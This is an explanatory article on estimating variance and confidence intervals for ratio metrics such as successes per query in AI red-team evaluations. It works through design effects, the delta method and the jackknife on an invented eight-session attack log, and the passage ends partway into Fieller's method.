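# Variance estimation for ratio metrics with correlated trials in AI evaluation

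## What a success-per-query rate estimates

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking an AI system to learn how it fails. Teams often summarize the results as a success-per-query rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of queries (messages) sent. This rate is a ratio metric, meaning that its numerator and denominator can both change if the team repeats the exercise. Estimating its variance means using a single run to estimate how much the rate would vary across runs. Textbook formulas assume that trials are independent, but trials in AI evaluation tend to share a prompt, a person, a chat session or a model, and the formulas then usually give error bars that are too narrow. Resampling methods such as the jackknife, which recomputes the rate with one piece of the data left out at a time, can account for this dependence if the analyst chooses the right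 piece to leave out.

Suppose two teams test the same chatbot. The prompt team draws 200 unrelated prompts from a large pool, sends each one once in a fresh chat, and counts 30 successes. The session team asks ten people to hold one long chat each, with 20 queries per chat, and also counts 30 successes. Both teams report 0.15 successes per query. But queries within a long chat will probably have similar outcomes, because a person who finds an approach that works tends to reuse it and a person who hasn't found one tends to keep failing. The session team therefore has less evidence than 200 independent queries would provide, and should report a wider error bar. How much wider depends on how similar the outcomes within a chat are and on what the team means to claim.

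### The quantity behind the number

In medical statistics, *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the estimand (a precise description of the quantity a study aims to estimate) from the estimator (the method of calculation) and the estimate (the resulting number). Both red teams have an estimate of 0.15 and use a ratio estimator, which divides one random total by another, but neither has named its estimand. To define one, an AI evaluator would have to specify the population, how data are acquired and handled, the measurement, and the rule for aggregating measurements into one figure (Binette and Reiter, 2024, *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*).

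*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate (ASR) in red teaming as an estimate of a population probability defined by a threat model. The threat model consists of a success criterion, which determines what counts as undesirable behaviour; a distribution over attack goals, the harmful requests an attacker might want the system to fulfil; and a set of conditions, which cover the attacker's knowledge and resources and the system's configuration. In the simplest case, the estimand is the probability that a single try at a goal drawn at random from the distribution meets the criterion. A real study has only a finite list of prompts to represent the goal distribution and a fallible judge to apply the criterion.

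They also point out that an ASR, despite its name, usually counts goals rather than attacks. If each of the ten people on the session team pursued one goal and succeeded at least once, the team could report an ASR of 100% over goals and 0.15 successes per query. Both figures would be correct because they estimate different quantities. Crediting a goal after any one success in many tries raises the goal-level figure.

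Chouldechova and her co-authors argue that two ASRs can be compared only if their estimands are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and the numbers are valid measurements of those estimands. In their analogy, a drug trial lacks conceptual coherence if it compares two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. They also looked at ten prompts filed under political activity in an earlier study of jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse). Only one asked for something that would clearly break the usage policy, seven were borderline, and two clearly did not break it. Sending those ten prompts another thousand times would narrow the error bar but would not make the measurement valid.

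The problem with the political prompts is bias. If a team repeated its whole study many times with fresh draws, bias would be the gap between the average of the estimates and the estimand. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, and the standard error is its square root, in the same units as the estimate. Low bias alone does not make an estimate useful. Binette and Reiter repeatedly trained a linear model and a decision tree to predict Californian house prices, and scored both by cross-validation, which tests a model on data held out of its training. The scores had almost no bias, averaging 4.00 for the linear model, whose true squared error was 4.02, and 0.553 for the much better tree, whose true squared error was also 0.553. Yet cross-validation ranked the two models in the wrong order in 75.3% of the repetitions.

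A 95% confidence interval is computed by a procedure whose intervals should contain the estimand in 95% of repetitions. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which they actually do. The textbook calculation is adequate for the prompt team. The standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or about 0.025, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.15, from 0.10 to 0.20.

### Every query equal, or every session equal

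An analyst can average over sessions in two natural ways. Dividing total successes by total queries gives each query equal weight, while averaging the sessions' success rates gives each session equal weight. The two results agree when every session has the same number of queries, such as 20.

The ratio of totals and the mean of the session rates can differ greatly when session lengths vary. Kahan and colleagues describe a hypothetical trial in which a treatment has an effect of 5 in three clusters of 10 patients and an effect of 1 in three clusters of 100. The average effect is 1.4 over patients and 3 over clusters. Similarly, suppose three short chat sessions each have 5 successes in 10 queries, and three long ones each have 10 successes in 100. The ratio of totals is 45/330, or 14%, while the mean of the session rates is 30%.

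Both figures are valid, but they estimate different quantities. The ratio of totals estimates the share of queries that succeed, which matters to a company that wants to know how much harmful output a given volume of traffic produces. The mean of session rates estimates the success rate of a typical session, which matters more if the subject is the attacker. The two differ when session length is related to outcome, which statisticians call informative cluster size. An obvious cause in red teaming is that people stop when they succeed. Suppose every query has an independent 10% chance of success and each session ends at its first success. Over many sessions, the ratio of totals approaches 10%, while the mean of session rates approaches about 26%, because a session that succeeds on its first query scores 100% and counts as much as a session of forty queries.

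The stopping rule also shows why ratio estimators have some inherent bias. With ten such sessions, the ratio of totals averages about 11% over repeated studies instead of 10%. With a hundred sessions, it averages about 10.1%. The bias arises because the denominator is random, and an unusually small denominator raises the ratio by more than an equally unusual large one lowers it. This bias shrinks as the number of sessions grows, unlike the bias from badly chosen prompts.

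Software can change the estimand without the analyst noticing. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, simulated yes-or-no data in which larger clusters had higher success rates. The true rate per observation was 0.667, and weighting every cluster equally would have given a little under 0.5. A mixed-effects model, a standard regression that lets each cluster have its own level, gave 0.547, which matched neither. Kahan and colleagues explain that such models weight clusters by their statistical precision, which depends partly on cluster size and partly on how alike the members of a cluster are. Weighting by precision is sensible if all clusters share one underlying rate, but in this simulation the rates differed.

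Success per query has many relatives:

- Cost per solved task is total spending divided by the number of tasks solved. The count on the bottom is random, and if the agent solves nothing the ratio does not exist.
- Precision is the share of a model's positive calls that are right. The number of positive calls changes with the sample.
- A relative attack rate is one system's rate divided by another's. If both systems face the same prompts, the top and bottom tend to rise and fall together, and the variance calculation has to include that.

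Web companies encountered this problem early. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) defines ratio metrics to include any metric whose unit of analysis is smaller than the unit of randomization, such as clicks per page view in an experiment that randomizes users. A red team that recruits people but measures success per query has the same problem.

### What correlation costs

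Two queries are independent if knowing how one turned out gives no help in predicting the other. A cluster is a group of trials that may fail this test because they share something. The usual measure of the sharing is the intracluster correlation, written ρ (rho), which is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

ρ = between-cluster variance / (between-cluster variance + within-cluster variance)

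Dreyhaupt, Mayer and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, explain the two ends of the scale with exam grades. At ρ = 0, a student's seminar group is unrelated to the grade. At ρ = 1, everyone in a group gets the same grade, though grades may differ between groups. For the session team, even a small ρ of 0.1 would mean that the sessions' underlying success rates vary widely, with a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of about 0.11. Some people would almost never succeed, and others would succeed a quarter of the time or more.

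The effect on the variance takes a few lines to derive. Let v be the variance of a single query's outcome, and let each session have m queries. The variance of the session's total is the sum of m individual variances, mv, plus a covariance of ρv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different queries. That comes to

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the queries were independent, the variance would be mv. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which is the actual variance divided by the variance under independence. It grows with m − 1 because each query can be correlated with the other m − 1 queries in its session. Averaging over several independent sessions of equal length leaves the factor unchanged.

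With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The session team's 200 queries therefore have an effective sample size of 200 / 2.9, or about 69 independent queries. The standard error rises by a factor of √2.9, from 0.025 to 0.043, and the interval widens to roughly 0.07 to 0.23. Even this interval is a bit too narrow, because ten sessions give only a rough estimate of how much sessions vary.

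The table gives the effective sample size of 200 queries for other session lengths and correlations.

| Queries per session | Sessions | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 40 | 192 | 143 | 91 |
| 20 | 10 | 168 | 69 | 30 |
| 50 | 4 | 134 | 34 | 13 |

Lengthening sessions soon adds little precision. With a fixed number of sessions K, the effective sample size approaches K/ρ as the sessions grow, so ten sessions at ρ = 0.1 are worth at most 100 independent queries. Any money left over is generally better spent on recruiting another person.

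The formula is better suited to planning than to analysis. It needs a value of ρ, which Dreyhaupt and colleagues warn cannot be estimated reliably from a few clusters. It also assumes that clusters have equal sizes and equal internal variances, which Deng and colleagues call unrealistic. Their simulated clusters were very unequal, averaging 2, 5 or 30 observations. Treating all the observations as independent gave a standard error of 0.0052, but the actual standard deviation of the estimates was 0.0090. The implied design effect is about 2.9 again, by coincidence. A nominal 95% interval based on the smaller figure would contain the true rate only about 75% of the time. A variance formula that used whole clusters as its units gave a standard error of 0.0091.

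### What a repeat of the study would change

A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary across hypothetical repetitions of the evaluation, so the analyst must decide what each repetition would redraw and what would stay fixed. That choice determines which unit to leave out in a jackknife or resample in a bootstrap.

With ρ still at 0.1, the session team's standard error depends on what the team is claiming. If the claim is only about these ten sessions, a repetition would send new queries within the same sessions. The differences between sessions are then fixed, so only the within-session variance counts, and the standard error is 0.024, slightly below the textbook value. If the claim is about other people holding other sessions, a repetition would recruit ten new people, and the same data give a standard error of 0.043. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*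 (Kahan, Blette and colleagues, 2024) describes the same choice in medicine, where the clusters in a trial may be the whole target population or a sample from a much larger one.

Benchmarks also raise the question of what a success rate estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance on the subject. The agency's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs wider intervals because the benchmark's questions are a sample from that universe. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

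*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) advises researchers to base the decision on the study design. They should adjust if they sampled whole clusters or assigned treatments to whole clusters. If they did neither, they should not adjust, even if adjusting would change the standard error. For a red team, the choice depends mostly on how the queries arose and what the claim is about. If the claim is about new prompts, the calculation should leave out one prompt at a time, together with every attempt at it. If the claim is about new attackers, it should leave out one person at a time, with all of that person's sessions and queries. Leaving out a whole person also accounts for correlation within sessions, but not for correlation from prompts that several people share.

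Some variation never appears in the log. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, asks evaluators to class each ingredient of an evaluation, such as the prompt wording or the model that grades the answers, as fixed or random. If the wording is classed as random but the study uses only one, adding test items narrows the interval around a value that is still off by that wording's effect, so coverage gets worse as data accumulate. In Messing's test on 141 safety items, the usual standard error was 43% too small and coverage fell to 80%, compared with 93% for intervals that accounted for the missing sources of variation.

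Both red teams tested a single chatbot. They can treat it as fixed and report its success rate, with an error bar for how much that rate would vary with new prompts or new people. For a claim about chatbots in general, the sampling unit is the model, and each team has a sample of one. No resampling method can estimate how much models differ from a single model.

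## A small attack log: estimating bias and variance with the jackknife

Once a team has decided that a repeat of its study would draw new sessions, it needs only the number of queries and the number of successes from each session. The invented log below has eight sessions, few enough to work through by hand. Each was held by a different person with the same chatbot, and the team wants the success rate per query for people like these eight.

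| Session | Queries (x) | Successes (y) | Session's own rate | Residual (y − Rx) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0.100 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 0.000 | −2 |
| C | 40 | 2 | 0.050 | −2 |
| D | 10 | 3 | 0.300 | 2 |
| E | 30 | 1 | 0.033 | −2 |
| F | 50 | 9 | 0.180 | 4 |
| G | 20 | 1 | 0.050 | −1 |
| H | 20 | 3 | 0.150 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 20 | | 0 |

The success rate per query is R = 20/200 = 0.10. The mean of the eight session rates is 0.108, but it estimates a different quantity, so the difference between them is not bias.

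The last column shows each session's residual, which is its number of successes minus the number expected at the overall rate of 10%. Session F had 9 successes in 50 queries, so its residual is 9 − 5 = 4. The residuals sum to zero by construction. Most of what follows depends on their sizes and on which sessions they belong to.

### Bias and variance from one expansion

Let G be the number of sessions, here eight (session G is just the seventh of them). Let x̄ and ȳ be the mean queries and mean successes per session in the log, and let μx and μy be the same means over all the sessions the team might have drawn. The estimand is θ = μy/μx. For each session define e = y − θx, a residual measured from the true rate instead of the estimated one. Its population mean is zero. Since R = ȳ/x̄,

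R − θ = (ȳ − θx̄)/x̄ = ē/x̄.

This is exact, but the x̄ on the bottom changes from study to study. A Taylor expansion replaces 1/x̄ with a constant and a correction:

1/x̄ ≈ (1/μx) × [1 − (x̄ − μx)/μx]

R − θ ≈ ē/μx − ē(x̄ − μx)/μx².

The first term averages zero over repeated studies, so it adds no bias. The second is a product of two quantities that both depend on which sessions the team happened to draw. Its average is a covariance, and the covariance of two means over G independent sessions is the covariance within a single session divided by G. So

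bias ≈ −Cov(e, x)/(Gμx²) = (θσx² − σxy)/(Gμx²),

where σx² is the variance of session length and σxy is the covariance of length and successes. This is a bias of order 1/G, meaning that twice as many sessions halve it.

The θσx² term in the numerator is the upward bias from the random denominator. The σxy term offsets it, because longer sessions usually have more successes. If the expected number of successes is strictly proportional to length, the two terms cancel. In the log, the sample variance of length is 200 and the sample covariance is 25.7, so the estimated bias is (0.1 × 200 − 25.7)/(8 × 25²), or −0.0011. The estimate is negative because the longest session also had a high success rate.

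Deng and colleagues give the same expression in their recipe for a ratio's confidence interval, but they add it to the estimate. The expression estimates the bias itself, so an analyst should subtract it, which gives 0.1011 here.

The variance comes almost entirely from the first term of the expansion. The mean of G independent residuals has variance σe²/G, so

Var(R) ≈ σe²/(Gμx²).

This is the delta method, which treats a curved function as a straight line near its estimated value. To use it, the analyst replaces θ with R, μx with x̄, and σe² with the sample variance of the residuals. The squared residuals in the table sum to 34. Dividing by G − 1 = 7 gives 4.86, and dividing that by 8 × 25² gives a variance of 0.00097. The standard error is 0.0312.

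Multiplying out the residual variance shows where it comes from:

s_y² − 2R·s_xy + R²·s_x² = 8 − 5.14 + 2 = 4.86.

An analyst who treated the 200 queries as a fixed number would keep only the 8 and get a standard error of 0.0400. This is too large because sessions with more queries tended to have more successes, and dividing total successes by total queries removes some of that shared variation.

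Web companies use this formula routinely. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) treats a click-through rate as clicks per user divided by page views per user, with the user as the unit. Deng and colleagues describe the same calculation running daily on Microsoft's experiment platform, where it is attractive because it needs only a few sums that many machines can compute in parallel. Deng and colleagues also advise keeping clusters close to equal in size, because variation in size contributes to the variance. A red team can partly follow that advice by giving everyone the same query budget, though people who stop at their first success will still produce sessions of different lengths.

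*Variance Reduction in Ratio Metrics for Efficient Online Experiments* (2024) describes an alternative called linearisation, which replaces the ratio with the numerator minus a constant times the denominator. If the constant is R, each session's new value is its residual, and ordinary methods for means apply.

The delta method drops the later terms of the expansion, so it is least accurate when there are few sessions. Knottnerus and Scholtus (2019) derived small-sample corrections for it in *On a new estimator for the variance of the ratio estimator*.

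### Leaving out one session at a time

The jackknife estimates both bias and variance without calculus. The analyst removes session A, with all its queries and successes, and recomputes the ratio from the other seven sessions, which gives 19/190, or 0.1000. Putting A back and removing B gives 20/180, or 0.1111. Repeating this for every session produces eight leave-one-out ratios, written R(−g), where g is the removed session. Later steps use the last two columns of the table.

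| Session left out | What remains | R(−g) | Pseudo-value | Delta-method counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19/190 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 | 0.10 |
| B | 20/180 | 0.1111 | 0.0222 | 0.02 |
| C | 18/160 | 0.1125 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| D | 17/190 | 0.0895 | 0.1737 | 0.18 |
| E | 19/170 | 0.1118 | 0.0176 | 0.02 |
| F | 11/150 | 0.0733 | 0.2867 | 0.26 |
| G | 19/180 | 0.1056 | 0.0611 | 0.06 |
| H | 17/180 | 0.0944 | 0.1389 | 0.14 |
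| Mean | | 0.0998 | 0.1016 | 0.10 |

The mean of the leave-one-out ratios is 0.09977 before rounding, slightly below R. The bias estimate is

(G − 1) × (mean of R(−g) − R) = 7 × (0.09977 − 0.10000) = −0.0016,

and subtracting it from R gives a corrected estimate of 0.1016.

The multiplier of 7 follows from the 1/G rule. Suppose the expected value of the ratio is θ + a/G with G sessions, for some constant a. With one fewer session, it is θ + a/(G − 1). The difference is a/[G(G − 1)], so multiplying by G − 1 gives a/G, which is the bias. The correction removes that term and leaves an error of order 1/G².

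Deming (1963), in *On the Correction of Mathematical Bias by Use of Replicated Designs*, drew this as a graph. The horizontal axis is one divided by the number of units, so an infinitely large study is at zero. On this log, the full ratio of 0.1000 goes at 1/8 and the leave-one-out mean of 0.0998 at 1/7. A straight line through the two points has a height of 0.1016 at zero on the horizontal axis.

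Maurice Quenouille developed the idea while looking for a way to reduce bias in small samples. Sawyer (2005), in *Resampling Data*, dates it to Quenouille's 1949 paper on correlation in time series. In 1956 Quenouille set out the general conditions. If an estimator approaches the truth as the sample grows, has a Taylor expansion, and depends on a fixed number of well-behaved summary quantities such as means and variances, then its bias is a series in powers of 1/n, where n is the sample size, and the correction removes the 1/n term.

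According to *A New Bias Reducing Modification of the Finite Population Ratio Estimator*, Quenouille's 1956 method for ratios used half-samples. It doubles the full-sample ratio and subtracts the mean of the ratios from the two halves. In this log, sessions A to D have a rate of 6/80 and sessions E to H a rate of 14/120, so the corrected estimate is 0.104. Putting A, C, E and G in one half and the rest in the other gives exactly 0.100. Leaving out one session at a time avoids this dependence on how the analyst splits the log. In 1959, James Durbin published a note applying Quenouille's correction to ratios, and M. R. Mickey derived an estimator by averaging leave-one-out ratios.

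Deming's own example came from a telephone company that wanted to know the average cost of repairing two kinds of equipment on its poles, repeaters and loading coils. The company surveyed poles in ten subsamples of identical design. Repairs cost $6,620 for 77 items, or $85.97 each, and the jackknife correction lowered the average to $85.20.

Three of the ten subsamples contained no loading coils, so the cost per loading coil was undefined in those three. The leave-one-out ratios are all defined as long as the rare item appears in at least two subsamples. This also helps a red team that reports cost per successful attack. Session B has no successes, so it has no cost per success of its own, but each of the eight leave-one-out totals contains at least 11 successes.

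### From bias to variance

Survey statisticians were already using the spread between parts of a sample to judge its error. Hall (2003), in *A Short Prehistory of the Bootstrap*, describes how P. C. Mahalanobis surveyed crops in India in the 1940s with two interleaved half-samples and used the difference between their results to gauge the margin of error. Different investigators gathered the two half-samples, so the difference also included some of their measurement error.

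In 1958 John Tukey noticed that Quenouille's leave-one-out values could supply a variance for almost any estimator. Sawyer explains the name: Tukey thought the method would be as handy to a statistician as a folding knife is to someone outdoors. The formula is

Var(R) ≈ [(G − 1)/G] × Σ [R(−g) − mean of R(−g)]².

In the log, the squared deviations sum to 0.001301. Multiplying by 7/8 gives 0.001139, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0337. Some analysts measure the deviations from R instead of from the leave-one-out mean. Here that changes the standard error only in the fifth decimal place.

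The multiplier looks wrong at first. The variance of an ordinary mean of eight numbers is their sum of squared deviations divided by 8 × 7, whereas this formula multiplies by 7/8. The reason is that any two leave-one-out ratios share six of their seven sessions, so they lie much closer together than independent results would. Pseudo-values put the spread back. The pseudo-value of session g is

G × R − (G − 1) × R(−g),

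which for session F is 8 × 0.10 − 7 × 0.0733 = 0.287. The analyst then treats the eight pseudo-values as if they were eight independent measurements. Their mean is 0.1016, the bias-corrected estimate. Their sample variance divided by 8 is 0.001139, the jackknife variance again.

Sawyer checks the procedure on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, using the mean as the estimate. Leaving out the 1 gives a mean of 3, so the pseudo-value is 4 × 2.5 − 3 × 3 = 1. The other three pseudo-values are 2, 3 and 4. For a mean, the pseudo-values are the data themselves, and the jackknife agrees exactly with the textbook formula. For other estimators, they take the place of data points, and each shows how much one unit influenced the estimate.

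A session's pseudo-value is not its success rate. Session D had a success rate of 0.30 on only ten queries, and its pseudo-value is 0.174. Session F had a success rate of 0.18 on fifty queries, and its pseudo-value is 0.287. Pseudo-values can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If session C had failed on all 40 of its queries, its pseudo-value would have been about −0.07.

### Why the jackknife and the delta method differ

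Both methods use the same residuals. With X for the total number of queries, a little algebra gives

R − R(−g) = (y − Rx)/(X − x).

Removing a session changes the ratio by that session's residual divided by the number of queries left. The jackknife pseudo-value is R + 7(y − Rx)/(X − x), and the delta method's equivalent, in the last column of the table, is R + (y − Rx)/25. The two are identical for a session of average length, because 7/175 is 1/25. The jackknife multiplies the residual by 7/150 for session F, about a sixth more than the delta method does, and by 8% less for the two ten-query sessions. Session F also has the largest residual, so the standard error rises from 0.0312 with the delta method to 0.0337 with the jackknife.

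*A Leisurely Look at the Bootstrap, the Jackknife, and Cross-Validation* (Efron and Gong, 1983) links the jackknife to the delta method through the infinitesimal jackknife. This version slightly lowers a data point's weight instead of deleting it, and it gives the same standard error as the delta method. The delta method therefore measures how the ratio would respond to a slight reduction in session F's weight, while the ordinary jackknife measures how the ratio changes when the session is removed.

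The algebra above is a special case of a regression result in *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2023). A success rate is the coefficient from regressing each query's outcome on a constant. Running that regression in the statistics package Stata, with standard errors clustered by session, gives a standard error of 0.0312, because the default formula reduces to the delta method in this case. Stata's jackknife option gives 0.0337.

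In extensive simulations by MacKinnon and his co-authors, the jackknife version tended to be more reliable when clusters were few or very unequal, as they are in most red-team logs. They also point out a weakness in the factor (G − 1)/G, which implicitly treats all clusters as the same size. Dropping session F, which contains a quarter of all the queries, is therefore treated like dropping any other session.

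### Leaving out single queries

A standard jackknife routine run on the raw log, which has one row per query, leaves out one query at a time. Removing any of the 20 successes gives 19/199, or 0.0955, and removing any of the 180 failures gives 20/199, or 0.1005. The average of all 200 results is exactly 0.10, so the estimated bias is zero. The standard error is 0.0213.

| Method | Unit | Standard error | Implied design effect | Effective sample size |
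|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial formula | Query | 0.0212 | 1.0 | 200 |
| Leave out one query | Query | 0.0213 | 1.0 | 199 |
| Delta method | Session | 0.0312 | 2.2 | 93 |
| Leave out one session | Session | 0.0337 | 2.5 | 79 |

The first two rows nearly match because, with single queries as the units, leaving one out always gives a denominator of 199, and the ratio is just a mean of ones and zeros. The pseudo-values are 1 for each success and 0 for each failure, and the jackknife variance is 0.1 × 0.9/199, the binomial formula with 199 in place of 200. The resampling adds nothing to the textbook calculation and relies on the same assumption of independence.

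This calculation doesn't use session labels, so the way successes are spread across sessions can't change its result. If all 20 queries in session H had succeeded and every other query had failed, leaving out one query at a time would still give a standard error of 0.0213. Leaving out one session at a time would give 0.104, slightly larger than the estimate itself, which is reasonable for a rate that rests entirely on one person.

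Larger batches do not solve the problem if the analyst forms them at random. Sawyer describes a block jackknife, which removes equal-sized blocks of observations when a sample is too large for single deletions to be informative. Eight random blocks of 25 queries would each mix queries from several sessions, and on average they would give the binomial answer again. The blocks have to keep dependent queries together. In *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models*, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023) call the cluster the fundamental unit of inference for clustered data.

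The session can also be too small a unit. Suppose the same person ran sessions D and F. Both had high success rates, perhaps because that person is good at finding weaknesses. If we treat the two sessions as one unit and leave them out together, the log has seven independent units, and the standard error rises from 0.034 to 0.044.

### The weight of session F

Session F contains a quarter of the queries and nearly half the successes. It contributes 54% of the sum of squares in the jackknife variance and 47% of the corresponding sum in the delta method. Without session F, the success rate would be 0.073. Removing any other single session changes the rate by at most 0.013.

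MacKinnon and his co-authors distinguish a cluster's leverage, which is its potential to change the result, from its influence, which is the change that actually occurs when an analyst removes it. For a simple rate, leverage is the cluster's share of the queries. Session F has 25% of the queries, twice the average of 12.5%. MacKinnon and his co-authors suggest that twice the average is probably not high leverage and that five times the average probably is, so session F is not alarmingly long. Its influence comes from being both fairly long and unusually successful.

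The team should read the influential session's transcript, because the judge may have miscounted, or one approach may have worked nine times in slightly different wording. But the team shouldn't drop the session just because it is influential. Without it, the other seven sessions give a jackknife standard error of 0.025, which looks more precise only because the calculation omits the best evidence of how much people differ.

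Most of the estimated variance for Deming's telephone data, about two thirds, also comes from one subsample, which has 13 items that were unusually cheap to repair. His ten pseudo-values imply a standard error of about $10.27.

### Why the jackknife variance tends to be too large

Efron and Stein (1981), in *The Jackknife Estimate of Variance*, proved that the sum of squared deviations, before it is multiplied by (G − 1)/G, is on average at least as large as the true variance of the estimate from G − 1 units. In this log, that sum is 0.001301. Multiplying by the factor scales it down from the variance for seven sessions to the variance for eight, assuming that variance shrinks in proportion to 1/G.

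The jackknife can overestimate variance because it counts some of the variation more than once. Some of the variation in an estimate comes from each session alone, some from pairs of sessions, because the effect of one depends on the other, and some from larger groups. In expectation, the jackknife sum counts the variance from single sessions once, from pairs twice, from triples three times, and so on. A plain mean has only the single-session part, so nothing is overcounted. A ratio also has pair effects, because the same number of extra successes changes it less when the other sessions are long. These effects are usually small, and the overcounting shrinks as the number of sessions grows.

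An error in this direction is safer for a safety evaluation because the team claims slightly less than the data support. But the theorem describes an average over many studies, and the estimate from any one log can easily be too small. A team that had not recruited the person in session F would have reported a standard error of 0.025, with no sign that anything was missing. The theorem also assumes independent units, so it does not apply when an analyst leaves out single queries.

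### When the jackknife can be trusted

The jackknife needs a smooth statistic, meaning that a small change in the data produces a correspondingly small change in the estimate. *A General Theory for Jackknife Variance Estimation* shows that the jackknife variance of a sufficiently smooth estimator converges to the correct value as the number of units grows. A ratio of totals is smooth enough as long as its denominator stays well away from zero. Efron (1979) notes in *Bootstrap Methods* that the jackknife gets the variance of a median, which is not smooth enough, wrong even in very large samples.

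The units must also be independent, and there should be many of them. For the default clustered formula, MacKinnon and colleagues suggest that inference is fairly reliable with about 50 or more clusters of similar size and makeup. Even with far more clusters, it can be very unreliable if one or two are much larger than the rest. Eight sessions are well below this guideline, so 0.0337 is a rough figure, and any interval built from it has to allow for that.

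A simulation by Efron and Gong shows how rough such a figure can be. They drew samples of 15 normally distributed observations and used the jackknife to estimate the standard error of a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values before averaging. The true standard error was 0.286. The jackknife estimates averaged 0.280, so there was little bias, but their standard deviation was 0.084. A typical estimate was off by roughly 30%, even with almost twice as many units as this log has, all equally weighted.

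### When bias correction is not worth making

The estimated bias in the log is 0.0016, and the standard error is 0.0337, about twenty times larger. Mean squared error, the average squared distance of an estimate from the truth, is the variance plus the square of the bias. If the true bias were 0.0016, removing it without increasing the variance would reduce the root mean squared error by about 0.1%. Even a bias a quarter as large as the standard error would increase it by only 3%. Deming's correction of 77 cents was similarly small compared with a standard error of more than $10.

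The correction also adds noise, because the bias estimate is noisy. Without session F, the jackknife bias estimate changes sign, to +0.0030 for the remaining seven sessions. The corrected ratio is also more sensitive to F, falling by 0.031 when F is removed, while the plain ratio falls by 0.027. For a single success rate, it is therefore usually better to report the plain ratio, use the jackknife for its standard error, and check that the estimated bias is small relative to that error. The case for the plain ratio gets stronger with more sessions, because bias shrinks in proportion to 1/G and the standard error only in proportion to 1/√G. In simulations by Deng and colleagues with 200 or more units, adding a bias term changed the coverage of their intervals by less than 0.1 percentage points.

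Correcting the bias becomes worthwhile when a team averages many ratios, each estimated from a few sessions. Suppose it tests 100 categories of harm, runs eight fresh sessions like these in each, and reports the mean of the 100 success rates. Averaging cancels much of the random error, reducing the standard error of the mean to about 0.0034, but a bias of −0.0016 in every category remains and is now nearly half the standard error. The team could correct each category's ratio before averaging, or it could pool the successes and queries from all the categories into one ratio if it wants to know the pooled rate.

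## The same log: building a confidence interval

The eight-session log has a success rate of 0.10 per query and a jackknife standard error of 0.0337. The quickest interval to compute extends one standard error either side of the estimate, from 0.066 to 0.134. If the estimate is normally distributed and the standard error is accurate, such an interval contains the true rate about 68% of the time. With a standard error estimated from only eight sessions, the figure is nearer 65%.

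Arawjo (2026) complains in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI labs usually plot one-standard-error bars, often without a label, and that readers take them for near-certain ranges. Suppose two systems have equal standard errors from separate samples, and their one-standard-error bars just touch. If the systems were equal, a gap at least that large would still occur about 16% of the time. If their 95% intervals just touch, that probability is about 0.6%. Two 95% intervals can therefore overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant, so a comparison of two systems should use an interval for the difference itself.

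### Student's t and the log scale

The usual multiplier of 1.96 treats the standard error as known. Student's t distribution allows for a standard error estimated from few units, and its multiplier depends on the degrees of freedom, here the number of sessions minus one. With 7 degrees of freedom it is 2.365, so the interval is

0.10 ± 2.365 × 0.0337, or 0.020 to 0.180.

The naive binomial interval, which treats all 200 queries as independent, is 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.0212, or 0.058 to 0.142. That is about half as wide. Most of the difference comes from using queries rather than sessions as the unit, since the session jackknife with the same 1.96 multiplier would give 0.034 to 0.166.

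The t interval is symmetric, which suits a low success rate badly. If the standard error were a quarter larger, the lower limit would be almost exactly zero, and beyond that it would be negative. A common remedy is to build the interval for the logarithm of the rate and convert back. The standard error of ln R is approximately the standard error of R divided by R, or 0.337, and 2.365 × 0.337 = 0.798. Since e^0.798 is 2.22, the analyst divides and multiplies the estimate by 2.22:

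0.10 / 2.22 = 0.045 and 0.10 × 2.22 = 0.222.

Jackknifing ln R directly, instead of using the approximation, gives 0.042 to 0.236.

The log interval reaches much further up than down, even though one unusually successful session pulled up the rate in this log. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, explains why this is the right direction. When a population has a long right tail, a sample often contains too few of the extreme cases, which makes both the estimate and its standard error too small. A good interval has to reach far to the right to guard against this. In red teaming, the missing cases would be the rare people who are very good at attacking.

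Working on the log scale also gives equivalent intervals for successes per query and queries per success. This log has 200/20 = 10 queries per success, and inverting the log-scale limits gives 4.5 to 22. Starting with queries per success and taking logarithms gives the same limits. The plain t interval doesn't have this property. Inverting its limits gives 5.6 to 49 queries per success, while jackknifing queries per success directly gives 0.6 to 19.4, which includes impossible values below one. The log scale fails when there are no successes, since zero has no logarithm.

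### Fieller's method

Edgar Fieller's method avoids approximating the ratio by testing a mean instead. For each candidate rate θ, the analyst computes every session's residual, y − θx. If θ is the true rate, these residuals average zero over the population of sessions, which the analyst can test with an ordinary t-test. Fieller's interval consists of every θ that the test does not reject.

The test statistic is the mean residual divided by its standard error:

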